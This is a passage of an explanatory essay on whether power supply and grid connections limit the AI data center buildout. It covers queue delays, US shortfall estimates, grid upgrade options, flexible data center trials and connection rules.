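AI didn't create the connection queues. In the United States, they grew long while electricity use was barely rising. Gillett (2026), in the Works in Progress newsletter essay *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, reports that the median wait to connect a power plant had reached 55 months by 2023. Nearly nine-tenths of the rise from 20 months in 2005 to 60 in 2025 therefore came before 2024. Many of the plants that connected in 2023 must have applied around 2018 or 2019, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

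AI also doesn't appear to be the main cause of the shortage worldwide. The IEA had already counted 1,500 GW of advanced-stage renewable projects waiting for grid connections in 2023, and data centers make up only about 6% of its latest total.

AI now makes the wait worse. Data centers need the same transformers, switchgear and engineers as power plants, and McKinsey warns that inflated data center requests disrupt equipment orders and complicate utilities' planning. A solar developer who applies today may wait longer because of AI, but would have waited years anyway.

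### Data centers' share of growth in demand

Data centers accounted for only 7 or 8% of the growth in worldwide electricity demand in 2025, an estimate that combines several IEA figures. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand grew 17% for data centers that year and 3% overall. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, so they added about 70 TWh, while the world as a whole added roughly 930 TWh.

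Data centers' share of the growth in electricity demand hardly changes over the rest of the decade. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, an increase of 465 TWh. World demand will rise by about 6,200 TWh if it grows by 3.6% a year, as the agency forecasts. AI's share of that growth is smaller than data centers' as a whole, though the IEA expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple by 2030.

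The US estimates are four to ten times as high, ranging from 33% (Smith and colleagues) to 75% (McKinsey). So it is reasonable to call AI a main cause of rising electricity demand in the United States, but not worldwide.

One widely quoted comparison makes the US mismatch look worse than it has been so far, at least at the national level. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that power to data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000 and US grid capacity only 2%. Data centers took just 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth equals about 1% of the whole grid's capacity, or half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates continued, data center growth would not take up everything the grid added until about 2030, when data centers would have about 11% of capacity.

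### Northern Virginia and Dublin

The shortage is already serious in some places, but national totals don't show it. If one region has 30 GW of generation to spare and another is 20 GW short, the country appears to have 10 GW to spare. But without enough transmission lines between the two regions, a data center in the second still can't get power.

Data centers cluster more than most industries. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration in the world. Based on S&P Global's figures, Virginia had about a fifth of US data center demand in 2025, with less than 3% of the US population. Commercial customers, which include data centers, buy 59% of the electricity sold in the state, according to Arshad.

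Virginia lies mostly within PJM, the largest US grid. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. In the auction for 2027–2028, it secured enough capacity for a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of about 20%. That left it roughly 6.5 GW short, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the data center research firm SemiAnalysis. McKinsey also finds that the mid-Atlantic states have almost no spare generation.

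Ireland had a similar problem earlier. EirGrid has restricted new data centers around Dublin since 2021, before the generative AI boom, so ordinary cloud computing was enough to fill that part of the network. Ireland's data centers are a tiny share of the world total, but the local shortage can still delay a company that wants to connect in Dublin.

The local strain also shows up in prices. According to Arshad, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University used a model to estimate that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Increases that large would be hard to explain from data centers' 5% share of national capacity.

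The sites in these clusters are also getting larger. *AI energy use*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A utility can often supply a 20 MW building from an existing substation, but a 1 GW campus may need new high-voltage lines, large transformers and stronger circuit breakers, even in a region with plenty of power plants.

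### Too few power plants, or too few wires?

A region may be unable to serve a new data center because it has too few power plants to meet peak demand. Or it may have enough plants but lack the lines and substations to deliver their output. A new gas plant would help in the first case, but in the second it could join the same queue for a grid connection as the data center.

McKinsey's national balance covers only generation. It starts with about 40 GW of spare capacity in plants that operators can turn on when needed, adds 100 GW of new capacity that companies have committed to build, and subtracts 50 to 75 GW of old coal and gas plants due to close. That leaves 65 to 90 GW for new demand. McKinsey expects demand to grow by about 120 GW by 2030, so the country would be 30 to 55 GW short.

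Levitt and Giuffre, two analysts at S&P Global, reach a similar result with a different method. They estimate that the United States has about 70 GW of spare generation in the hours when supply is tightest, and expect this to stay about the same after accounting for new plants, closures and demand growth outside data centers. New data centers would need 85 GW by 2030, or about 100 GW of generating capacity including reserves.

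| US generation balance to 2030 | McKinsey | Levitt and Giuffre |
|---|---|---|
| Available for new demand | 65–90 GW | about 70 GW |
| Needed | about 120 GW | about 100 GW |
| Shortfall | 30–55 GW | about 30 GW |

The two teams almost agree on supply, so most of the difference between their shortfalls comes from demand. S&P Global has since raised its forecast for data centers in 2030 by more than half, which would make Levitt and Giuffre's shortfall larger. McKinsey's shortfall could also be too small, because its 120 GW of demand growth matches its figure for data centers alone. If both figures measure the same thing, McKinsey's estimate includes no added demand from new factories, heat pumps or electric cars.

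However, the shortfall depends heavily on plant closures. If no plants closed, McKinsey's figures would give a surplus of 20 GW, so supply would match demand if owners closed only 20 GW of old plants instead of 50 to 75 GW. That is possible, though it would mean more pollution. Levitt and Giuffre report that owners have delayed closing more than 37 GW of coal capacity since the start of 2023, or plan to avoid closing it by converting the plants to gas.

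Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect spare US capacity to fall below zero by 2027. Reserves would then be below the level grid planners require, which doesn't in itself mean blackouts. Solar farms and batteries are each adding more than 20 GW a year, but planners count only a fraction of that capacity toward meeting peak demand. A solar farm produces nothing after sunset, and a four-hour battery is little help in a shortage that lasts all night. After these discounts, they find that the US gains barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year. They also expect it to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026, which would use up that gain even while drawing only about 70% of their full power.

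### Does America already have enough electricity?

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for AI but can't get it to the right places, mainly because connecting anything to the grid takes so long. He points out that 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half of 2024. Every US grid also has more generation waiting to connect than it needs to meet peak demand.

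The idle capacity is real, but most of it is available only when demand is low. Levitt and Giuffre note that US coal plants and the most efficient gas plants ran at only 50 to 55% of capacity over the past decade. But a data center that runs day and night also needs power on the hottest afternoon of the year, when those plants are already in use. Gillett's argument works for most hours of the year, but a utility that promises uninterrupted service has to plan for the hours when demand is highest.

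The queue is even weaker evidence, because developers withdraw most of the projects they propose. In PJM, they have abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 even after signing connection agreements, more than half of it gas, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who blame refused permits, late equipment and failed financing. Gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a faster queue wouldn't produce many new gas plants before 2028.

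But Gillett is right that the shortages of wires and generation are hard to separate. When a finished solar farm can't connect because a line is full, the region has less generation for lack of wires. He estimates that PJM's 2025 auction, which cost electricity suppliers $14.7 billion, would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more had been connected. The United States is probably short of both, with wires the more common obstacle for a single large site and generation becoming a bigger obstacle toward 2030.

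### Which sites has power delayed?

The heads of the largest AI companies say they are limited by power supply. Gillett quotes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that every future data center will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg, who said Meta would build bigger AI clusters if it could get the energy. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called meeting that need a significant challenge.

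These companies know their own construction plans better than anyone else. But they also want faster permits and more public support for power projects, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem. Zuckerberg's statement is the most useful of the three because it describes what his own company would do differently.

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center in Memphis in 2024 despite a weak grid connection. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW at first, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines and ran the site partly off the grid for months.

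*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced three delays in detail, using company filings, permits and satellite images.

| Site | Original plan | What happened | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico | operating by late 2026 | first power now expected in 2029 | air permits, gas pipeline, local opposition |
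| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | about 25 MW running by then | late deliveries, slow installation of cooling and electrical equipment |
| Core Scientific, Texas | first deliveries by mid-2025 | delayed to late 2025 or beyond | permits, redesign for new Nvidia servers, weather, construction |

None of the three was mainly waiting for a grid connection. The New Mexico site comes closest, since its problem is power, but its developers planned to generate their own. They first applied to run gas turbines, but state regulators questioned the applications because the estimated emissions were so close to a legal threshold. They then switched to fuel cells, which also run on gas, but couldn't get quick approval for the pipeline. A state agency had refused to let it cross public land, and the federal regulator opened a full review.

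Three cases can't show how common grid delays are. Knuhtsen and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ways that construction goes wrong, and a project that never started because the utility turned it down wouldn't appear among late building sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, from the same firm, say utilities often promise a load, such as 500 MW, for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers, circuit breakers or network upgrades aren't ready. They don't name a site, but their example fits the equipment waits that manufacturers report.

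### Computing keeps growing

There is little sign so far that a lack of power is severely slowing the growth of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months in January 2026. The power capacity of AI data centers had reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

The forecasts for 2026 have also held steady. Over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues made a change of only about 1% to their estimate of what the largest cloud companies will have built for themselves in North America by the end of the year. Their estimate for data centers that other companies build and rent out changed by less than 5%. Most of the projects that newspapers described as canceled were at such an early stage that the firm had never expected them to open in 2026.

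More efficient chips help explain how computing can grow faster than the power supply. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power doubles every ten, so computing grows about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold. These rates imply that computing per watt rises about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient annually.

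Such fast growth also limits how long a shortage can delay AI. Suppose a lack of power kept 10% of the world's planned AI computing offline. With capacity doubling every seven months, the industry would reach any given total about one month late. A 30% shortfall would delay it by three and a half months. The delay would be much longer if the shortage grew every year, so the US balance for 2030 matters more than the delays of 2026.

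Computing has continued to grow, so grid constraints have not halted AI construction. But it might have grown faster with an unlimited power supply.

### Why companies can afford to work around the grid

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw about 1.2 GW and cost well over $40 billion, according to Gillett. Spread over the five years that an AI server typically lasts, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. At 80% of full draw, the campus would use 8.4 TWh a year. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $670 million, or 8% of the combined annual cost of the campus and its power. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the total by only 8%.

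A company in this position will usually pay much more for electricity if that lets it open sooner. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, uses this argument to conclude that US power supply will "probably" keep up with data centers. Its example is xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

Money can't remove every delay, as Oracle found in New Mexico. The IEA also doubts that on-site generation will be faster for data centers at scale while turbines are scarce. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, among the most pessimistic forecasters about the grid, still expect record data center construction to 2030. They think developers will provide their own power at well over half of new US sites from 2028. In that forecast, the grid shortage makes AI more expensive and more polluting but doesn't slow it much.

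The supply of chips also limits AI. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. As long as chipmakers sell everything they can produce, more grid connections would mainly change where companies install the chips and how soon they switch them on, not how many there are.

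A company can still run short of power while the industry runs short of chips. If Meta has chips on order but no site ready for them, a faster grid connection helps Meta. If it can't use the chips, a rival with a finished building may buy them instead, and the world's total computing capacity stays about the same.

### China has the power but not the chips

China is the best example of a country where power isn't the main limit. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), an article in Singapore's Straits Times, describes how China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it catch up in AI. Yet SemiAnalysis puts China's data center capacity at a little over 24 GW, against 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026, in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). This gap suggests that electricity supply isn't deciding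 the race.

The gap in computing is wider at the largest sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, since a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

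Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has an estimated computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

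Horinger doesn't seem to be short of power. Huawei's four finished buildings there have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that they will draw only 216 MW once all four are running. The lower figure reflects the surrounding district, where a reported 76% or so of server racks are occupied. If Huawei's buildings are typical of the district, about a quarter of their racks are empty. Weak demand could explain some of the empty racks, but an electricity shortage is an unlikely cause because Huawei chose the region partly for its energy.

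Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's, and it makes far fewer of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. Abundant electricity lets Huawei use more power for the same work, which partly makes up for the chips' inefficiency but not for how few Huawei can produce.

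The comparison is less informative about the United States, where companies can buy Nvidia's best chips and a missing substation is more likely to delay a site. It also depends on the export controls. If Chinese companies could buy as many advanced chips as they wanted, they could install them quickly in places with spare power, and slow American grid connections would become a much bigger disadvantage.

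## How much more could today's grids carry?

Grid companies build for the busiest hour of the year, so most of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. The United States used about 4,100 TWh of electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 470 GW. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), equates 76 GW with 10% of the country's combined peak demand, which puts the peak at about 760 GW. The load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand, is therefore a little over 60%.

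Lines have unused capacity even at the peak, because the N-1 rule reserves some for failures. In the valley example, the two lines can safely carry only half their combined 1,000 MW. Grid companies also tend to set a line's limit for hot, still weather, although the line could carry more on a cold or windy day.

Hosting capacity is the amount of generation, storage or load that a grid can safely accept before the operator must upgrade it. It depends on what the new customer wants. A substation may have no room for a data center that requires full power every hour, but plenty for one that will accept less during the few hours when the grid is most strained.

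### The IEA's estimate

The IEA estimates that better use of existing grids could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the advanced-stage projects in the world's queues, or 48 to 64% of the 2,500 GW. Non-firm connections, which let a project connect sooner if it accepts limits at certain times, account for 750 to 900 GW. Technical upgrades to existing lines and substations account for another 450 to 700 GW.

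The IEA's analysts based their estimate for non-firm connections on public statements by grid operators, regulators and governments in countries that already use such connections, then adjusted it for each region's power system and congestion. For the upgrades, they applied the gains reported in papers and case studies to each region's network, using data on line lengths, voltages, wire types, current limits and demand. They didn't check individual connections, and a full grid study could still rule some out.

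The IEA's regional breakdown of the extra capacity also includes China, which its queue survey left out. Spare capacity on a Chinese line can't connect a solar farm in Spain, so the estimate is a better guide to how much more power the world's grids could accept than to how much of the 2,500 GW they could connect.

The total may count some spare capacity twice. The ranges for non-firm connections and upgrades add up exactly to the overall range, so the IEA apparently did not subtract any overlap. But a non-firm solar farm and a line with a higher limit in cool weather may both rely on the same spare capacity in mild hours. The body of the IEA's chapter also gives a lower range for non-firm connections, 660 to 860 GW, which would reduce the total to between 1,110 and 1,560 GW.

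Developers may build only about 800 GW of the projects in the queue. Even if only half of the IEA's estimate proved usable, it would cover most of that, provided the capacity was in the right places.

### Connecting early, with conditions

In the valley example, the 150 MW solar farm needed a $60 million third line to pass the N-1 test. With a non-firm connection, its developer could instead agree to cut the farm's output to 50 MW whenever a line failed while the wind farms were running at full power.

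This would cost the developer very little. If one line were out of service for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, about 44 of those hours would fall in daylight. Cutting output by 100 MW in all of them would waste 4,400 megawatt-hours, less than 2% of what the farm would generate in a year if it averaged 20% of capacity. The operator would need reliable controls to make the cut before the surviving line overheated.

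Grid operators have long ordered power plants to change their output when lines are full, but they usually pay the owners and recover the cost from all customers. Owners of projects with non-firm connections are normally not paid for lost output, according to the IEA. In return, their projects connect sooner and they may pay lower charges.

Some contracts fix the limit in advance, for example with a permanent cap or a cap at set hours of the day. Others let the operator adjust the limit as conditions change, which uses the grid more fully but makes a project's income harder to predict. Lenders will also want to know which projects get cut first. In congested parts of Britain, National Grid starts with the most recently connected project, so new projects don't add to the risk for earlier ones. If an operator shares the cuts in proportion to size, each new project can increase the losses for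 all of them.

Several countries already use non-firm connections on a large scale:

- In the Netherlands, large users and batteries can get contracts that guarantee full power 85% of the time, with discounts of up to 50% on network tariffs. The transmission operator TenneT expects its new rules to free 9 GW, but by April 2025 it had applications for more than 70 GW.
- France has allowed wind and solar farms to connect with a fixed cap on output since 2021. The grid operator RTE estimates that this made room for 18 GW in four years.
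- Japan applies non-firm terms to new generators whether or not the local grid is full. Requests had reached 26 GW by October 2024.
- Denmark offers them to both generators and users. Operators there can order large users to reduce their demand, or disconnect them, at any time when the network is constrained.
- In Ireland, ESB Networks estimates that wider use could connect up to 1 GW.

By November 2025, 15 EU countries had introduced some form of flexible connection. But the figures for the Netherlands, France, Japan and Ireland add up to only 54 GW, and almost half of that is requests in Japan. The IEA's estimate of 750 GW or more is a long extrapolation from what countries have done so far. The Dutch applications show that demand for these contracts can far exceed the room available.

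### More power through the same lines

The IEA compares seven upgrades that work on existing lines and substations. The last column shows how much capacity each would add worldwide if operators used it alone.

| Upgrade | Capacity gain where used | Share of the world's grid it could cover | Lead time | Worldwide gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 5–15% | 1–2 years | 165–230 GW |
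| Dynamic transformer rating | 5–15% | 5–15% | 1–2 years | 75–115 GW |
| Topology optimization | 5–15% | 10–20% | 1–2 years | 75–120 GW |
| Advanced power flow control | 10–20% | 10–20% | 2–3 years | 165–260 GW |
| Storage used as transmission | 30–40% | 1–5% | 2–3 years | 95–140 GW |
| Reconductoring | 50–100% | 1–5% | 3–4 years | 255–320 GW |
| Voltage uprating | 100–200% | 1–5% | 4–7 years | 360–460 GW |

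The quickest and cheapest options rely on sensors and software. One is dynamic line rating, which replaces a line's fixed limit with one that changes with the weather. The heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so 25% more current produces 56% more heat, but on a cool or windy day the air can carry the extra heat away. Lines can typically carry 20 to 30% more than their fixed limit for around 90% of the year.

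The other 10% matters a great deal to some customers. A wind farm benefits from dynamic line rating because the wind that drives it often cools the line too. But a data center needs about as much power as usual on a hot, still afternoon, when the line may have no extra capacity. Dynamic transformer rating has the same weakness, because transformers can carry more power in cold weather, by around 10% on average.

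Power flow control addresses uneven loading on parallel lines. Electricity divides among these lines according to their impedance, or how strongly each one opposes the current, not according to how much each can carry. Suppose two 500 MW lines run side by side and one takes 60% of the power. That line reaches its limit when the pair carries 833 MW, while the other still has 167 MW to spare. A device that evened out the flow would let the pair carry 1,000 MW, a gain of 20% before any allowance for the N-1 rule. Such devices have freed more than 2 GW of capacity in northern England and 1.2 GW in Colombia. They can't help if every parallel line is already full.

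Topology optimization also redirects power, but with equipment the grid already has. Software searches for circuit breakers that operators could open or close to steer power away from a crowded line. In US case studies, this increased the flow through congested areas by more than 10%. But opening a breaker can remove a backup path, so engineers have to repeat the N-1 checks for each new arrangement.

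Batteries can do part of the job of a spare line. With a 200 MW battery at each end of the valley's two lines, the operator could send 700 MW through the lines instead of 500 MW. If one line failed, the valley battery would absorb 200 MW and the city battery would supply 200 MW, leaving 500 MW on the surviving line. Power plants would then have to adjust before the valley battery filled up or the city battery ran out. Australia already does something similar with a 300 MW battery near Geelong, which allows an extra 250 MW on the line between Victoria and New South Wales in summer. The battery holds 450 megawatt-hours, enough for less than two hours at 250 MW.

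Reconductoring means hanging better wires on the same towers. Advanced wires sag less when hot, so they can carry up to twice the power. The grid company can also usually avoid a full permitting process. About a fifth of US lines are candidates, particularly those shorter than 50 miles. Longer lines often reach voltage or stability limits before they overheat, so better wires help them less.

Raising the voltage can add the most capacity, but it typically requires new insulators and transformers, and often new towers. At the same current, a line's power is proportional to its voltage, so Norway's move from 300 to 420 kilovolts (kV) on some lines should add 40%. Ireland expects to quadruple capacity by doubling the voltage of rural lines from 10 to 20 kV. The gain is larger probably because the drop in voltage is the main limit on long rural lines, and doubling the voltage allows four times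 as much power for the same percentage drop.

### Why the gains don't add up

TenneT is fitting new wires to part of its 380 kV network, which raises the limit from 2.5 to 4 kiloamperes (kA). The most power such a line can carry is:

power = √3 × voltage × current

The old wires can carry 1.73 × 380 kV × 2.5 kA, or about 1,650 MW. The new ones can carry about 2,630 MW, 60% more. Suppose the transformer at the end of the line can handle only 2,000 MW.

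| Upgrade | Line limit | Transformer limit | Usable power | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,650 MW | 2,000 MW | 1,650 MW | none |
| Dynamic line rating (25% more) | 2,060 MW | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 350 MW |
| New wires | 2,630 MW | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 350 MW |
| New wires and dynamic line rating | 3,290 MW | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 350 MW |
| New wires and dynamic transformer rating (10% more) | 2,630 MW | 2,200 MW | 2,200 MW | 550 MW |

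Either line upgrade adds 350 MW, and doing both adds no more than that, because the transformer then becomes the bottleneck. The dynamic transformer rating would have added nothing on the original line, but it adds 200 MW once the wires have been replaced. Engineers therefore have to choose a combination of upgrades for each site.

The same thing happens across a whole network. Adding up the IEA's seven worldwide ranges gives 1,190 to 1,645 GW, but its combined estimate is only 450 to 700 GW, about 40% as much. By coincidence, the sum nearly matches the IEA's overall range of 1,200 to 1,600 GW, which includes non-firm connections.

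Most of the technology already works, so how quickly it spreads depends largely on grid operators. The IEA attributes the slow adoption of dynamic line rating mainly to operators' caution and to regulations that give them little reward for using lines more efficiently.

### Data centers that cut back at the peak

A large user could also fit on the grid by using less power in the hours when the grid is full. Norris and colleagues estimated how much new load of this kind US grids could accept without new power plants. They covered 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand, and assumed the new load would draw constant power except when it had to cut back.

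For each area, they took the seasonal peak that planners already expect to serve as the limit. They then added new load to the hourly record of past demand and worked out how much of it would have pushed the total above that limit:

share cut = energy above the limit ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a grid has a limit of 100 GW, and demand exceeds 90 GW for only 40 hours a year, averaging 95 GW in those hours. A new 10 GW load would take the total over the limit by an average of 5 GW in those hours, so its consumption would have to be cut by 200 gigawatt-hours a year. That is 0.23% of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours it would use if it ran at full power all year.

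| Share of its electricity the new load gives up | New load US grids could accept | Average length of each cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

In nearly 90% of the hours with a cut, the new load could keep at least half of its power. At the 0.5% level, PJM could add the most new load, 18 GW, though the shortfall in its 2027–2028 auction makes that figure less certain.

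Norris and colleagues left out transmission limits and didn't suggest that flexibility could replace new plants and lines. Supporters of flexible data centers now often cite the study's middle result, rounded to 100 GW. One such supporter is the AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, Nvidia, the software company Emerald AI and others launched in September 2026.

### How deep would the cuts be?

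Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) challenge the 100 GW figure most directly, in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. They used EPRI's model of the US power system, divided into 16 regions, with the power plants and batteries that existed in 2024. The model placed new load wherever it would need the fewest cuts. The hours in the table are national averages.

| New load | Electricity given up | Hours with any cut | Hours with cuts over 50% | Hours with cuts over 90% | Regions with a cut over 90% in at least one hour |
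|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 | 4 | 2 | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 26 | 3 | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 82 | 8 | 15 of 16 |

Both studies find that about 100 GW of new load would have to give up about 0.5% of its electricity. They also roughly agree on how deep the cuts would be. In the 100 GW case, the load keeps at least half of its power in 82% of the hours when its power is cut, close to the Duke figure of nearly 90%. Johnson and colleagues argue that the few remaining hours determine what a data center has to install. If it must be able to drop almost to zero for three hours a year, it needs either enough backup power for the whole site or customers who can tolerate a shutdown.

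Location reduces the room further. Developers have announced about 13 GW of new data center load for 2030 in the region that includes Virginia, but the model would put less than 4 GW there. If all 13 GW were built and no new power plants were added, data centers there would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. For these reasons, Johnson and colleagues consider the 100 GW figure about twice what is practical, even with ideal siting.

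They call their results upper bounds, mainly because the model leaves out local wires. But they also assume that every region had exactly the generating capacity it needed in 2024, so any region that had a surplus could accept more than the model shows. About 50 GW is a reasonable planning figure for generation, but it isn't a strict ceiling.

Relying on existing plants would also mean running old coal and gas plants more. Wholesale electricity prices would be 28% higher with 150 GW of new load than if companies could build new plants, though they would hardly differ at 50 GW.

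### What local wires allow

National studies can't show whether a particular substation has spare capacity. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) used one PJM utility's real transmission data to test six possible sites for a 500 MW data center. Google paid for the work and reviewed it before publication.

Two of the sites could take the data center's full expected peak of 435 MW at any time. The other four could guarantee only 154 to 326 MW, but the lines would have forced cuts in 7 to 35 hours a year. The best of the four would have needed a cut of at most 109 MW, a quarter of the peak. The worst would have needed a cut of 281 MW, or 65%, and one cut there would have lasted 16 hours. A shortage of generation across PJM would have added about 32 hours of cuts a year at every site.

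Brancucci and colleagues conclude that flexible data centers could reach full power three to five years sooner. That estimate largely reflects their assumptions that a data center and its basic connection take two years to build and major upgrades take five to seven. The data center would also have to secure its own generating capacity. The figures for hours and megawatts are stronger evidence because they come from the utility's network data. But the researchers mostly tested the sites one at a time, and several data centers on the same lines would use up the spare capacity much faster.

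Other models find that flexibility helps with local wires, but how much depends on the setup. In *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition*, Harvard's Salata Institute describes a simulation of sites for data centers of 1 to 2 GW. Letting them cut or shift their use raised the number of workable locations by only about 9 to 21%. *Grid Operational Benefit Analysis of Data Center Spatial Flexibility* (2025) modeled 1,450 MW of data centers that overloaded the network when their demand was fixed in place. Moving up to half of that demand between sites removed every overload, but this works only for a company with spare computers on a less crowded part of the grid.

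### Trials with real computers

Several trials have tested whether AI computers can cut their power on request. The first was in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how Emerald AI's software controlled 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center. On two days of high demand, the software reduced the chips' power by 25% over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours.

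The software lowered the chips' power limits, paused some jobs and gave others fewer chips. The researchers had sorted the jobs into four groups, allowing slowdowns of at most 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, none slowed by more than allowed.

The mix of jobs made this easier than it might be elsewhere. Most were training or fine-tuning, which can stop and resume from a saved copy. In the least flexible mix, 44% of the machines ran jobs that could not slow down, so cutting the whole cluster's power by 25% would mean cutting the other machines' power by about 45%. A data center that mostly handles users' questions might have much less work it can postpone. The researchers had also measured each job's behavior in advance, which a cloud company may not be able to do with its customers' jobs.

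A later trial in London was more demanding. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran a 130 kilowatt (kW) cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips for five days, and the software had no advance information about which jobs would arrive. National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one test, and held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours in others. It met all of its more than 200 power targets, and high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed while others waited.

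The same team also tried moving work between cities. They limited the power of a 60 kW cluster in Virginia for three hours and let simulated user requests move to an identical one in Chicago. Users of the Virginia cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin, which few people would notice. But the Chicago cluster's power use rose by only 3.1 kW, so the test moved little work.

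| Trial | Size | Cut | Duration | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 chips | 25% | 3 hours | flexible jobs slowed within agreed limits |
| London | 96 chips, 130 kW | 10–40% | 2–10 hours | low-priority jobs delayed, high-priority jobs nearly unaffected |
| Virginia to Chicago | 80 chips and 60 kW at each site | chip power limited to 375 watts | 3 hours | replies began about 30 milliseconds later |

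Emerald AI sells the software and employs most of the researchers, though the utilities set the targets in Phoenix and National Grid helped set them in London. The larger uncertainty is scale. A 500 MW data center is almost 4,000 times the size of the London cluster, and its cooling system would have to follow the same instructions. The trials are good evidence that software can cut power use by 25 to 40%. None came close to the cuts of more than 90% that Johnson and colleagues expect in the worst hours. Cuts that large would require batteries or generators.

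### Would operators agree to it?

McKinsey reports that data centers have shown little willingness to cut back AI work, partly because the computing is worth far more than the power. The Stargate campus in Texas costs $8 billion a year, or about $950 for each megawatt-hour it uses, compared with $80 for the electricity. A utility that paid the ordinary price of power for a cut would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the idle computers.

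An earlier connection is worth much more. Giving up 0.25% of its computing would cost the campus about $20 million a year, while a finished campus waiting for power would waste $8 billion a year. McKinsey similarly says that companies may accept non-firm power if the alternative is no power. Companies may therefore have been reluctant so far because the payments on offer were too low, and may still accept non-firm power to get connected.

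A company might still refuse if the contract didn't limit how often and how deeply the utility could cut its power, or if local air-quality rules stopped it from running backup generators during those cuts. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a November review of 17 markets, found that most policies to speed up data center connections are too new to evaluate.

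## Which connection rules shorten the queue?

Some queues have become much shorter since developers had to commit more money or prove they were ready to build. Britain's list of power plants and batteries shrank by about 60%, and the list of data centers at Ohio's largest utility shrank by about 80%. There is no good evidence yet that either grid connects more capacity each year as a result.

### The trouble with first come, first served

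For years, many grid operators processed applications in the order they arrived. Suppose a line has 500 MW of spare capacity, and a developer with no land or money applies for 400 MW of it. Three years later, a second developer, who has land, permits and a lender, applies for 300 MW. The engineers have to assume that the first project will be built, which leaves only 100 MW, so they tell the second developer to wait for a new line. If the first developer then gives up, the second project could have used the existing line.

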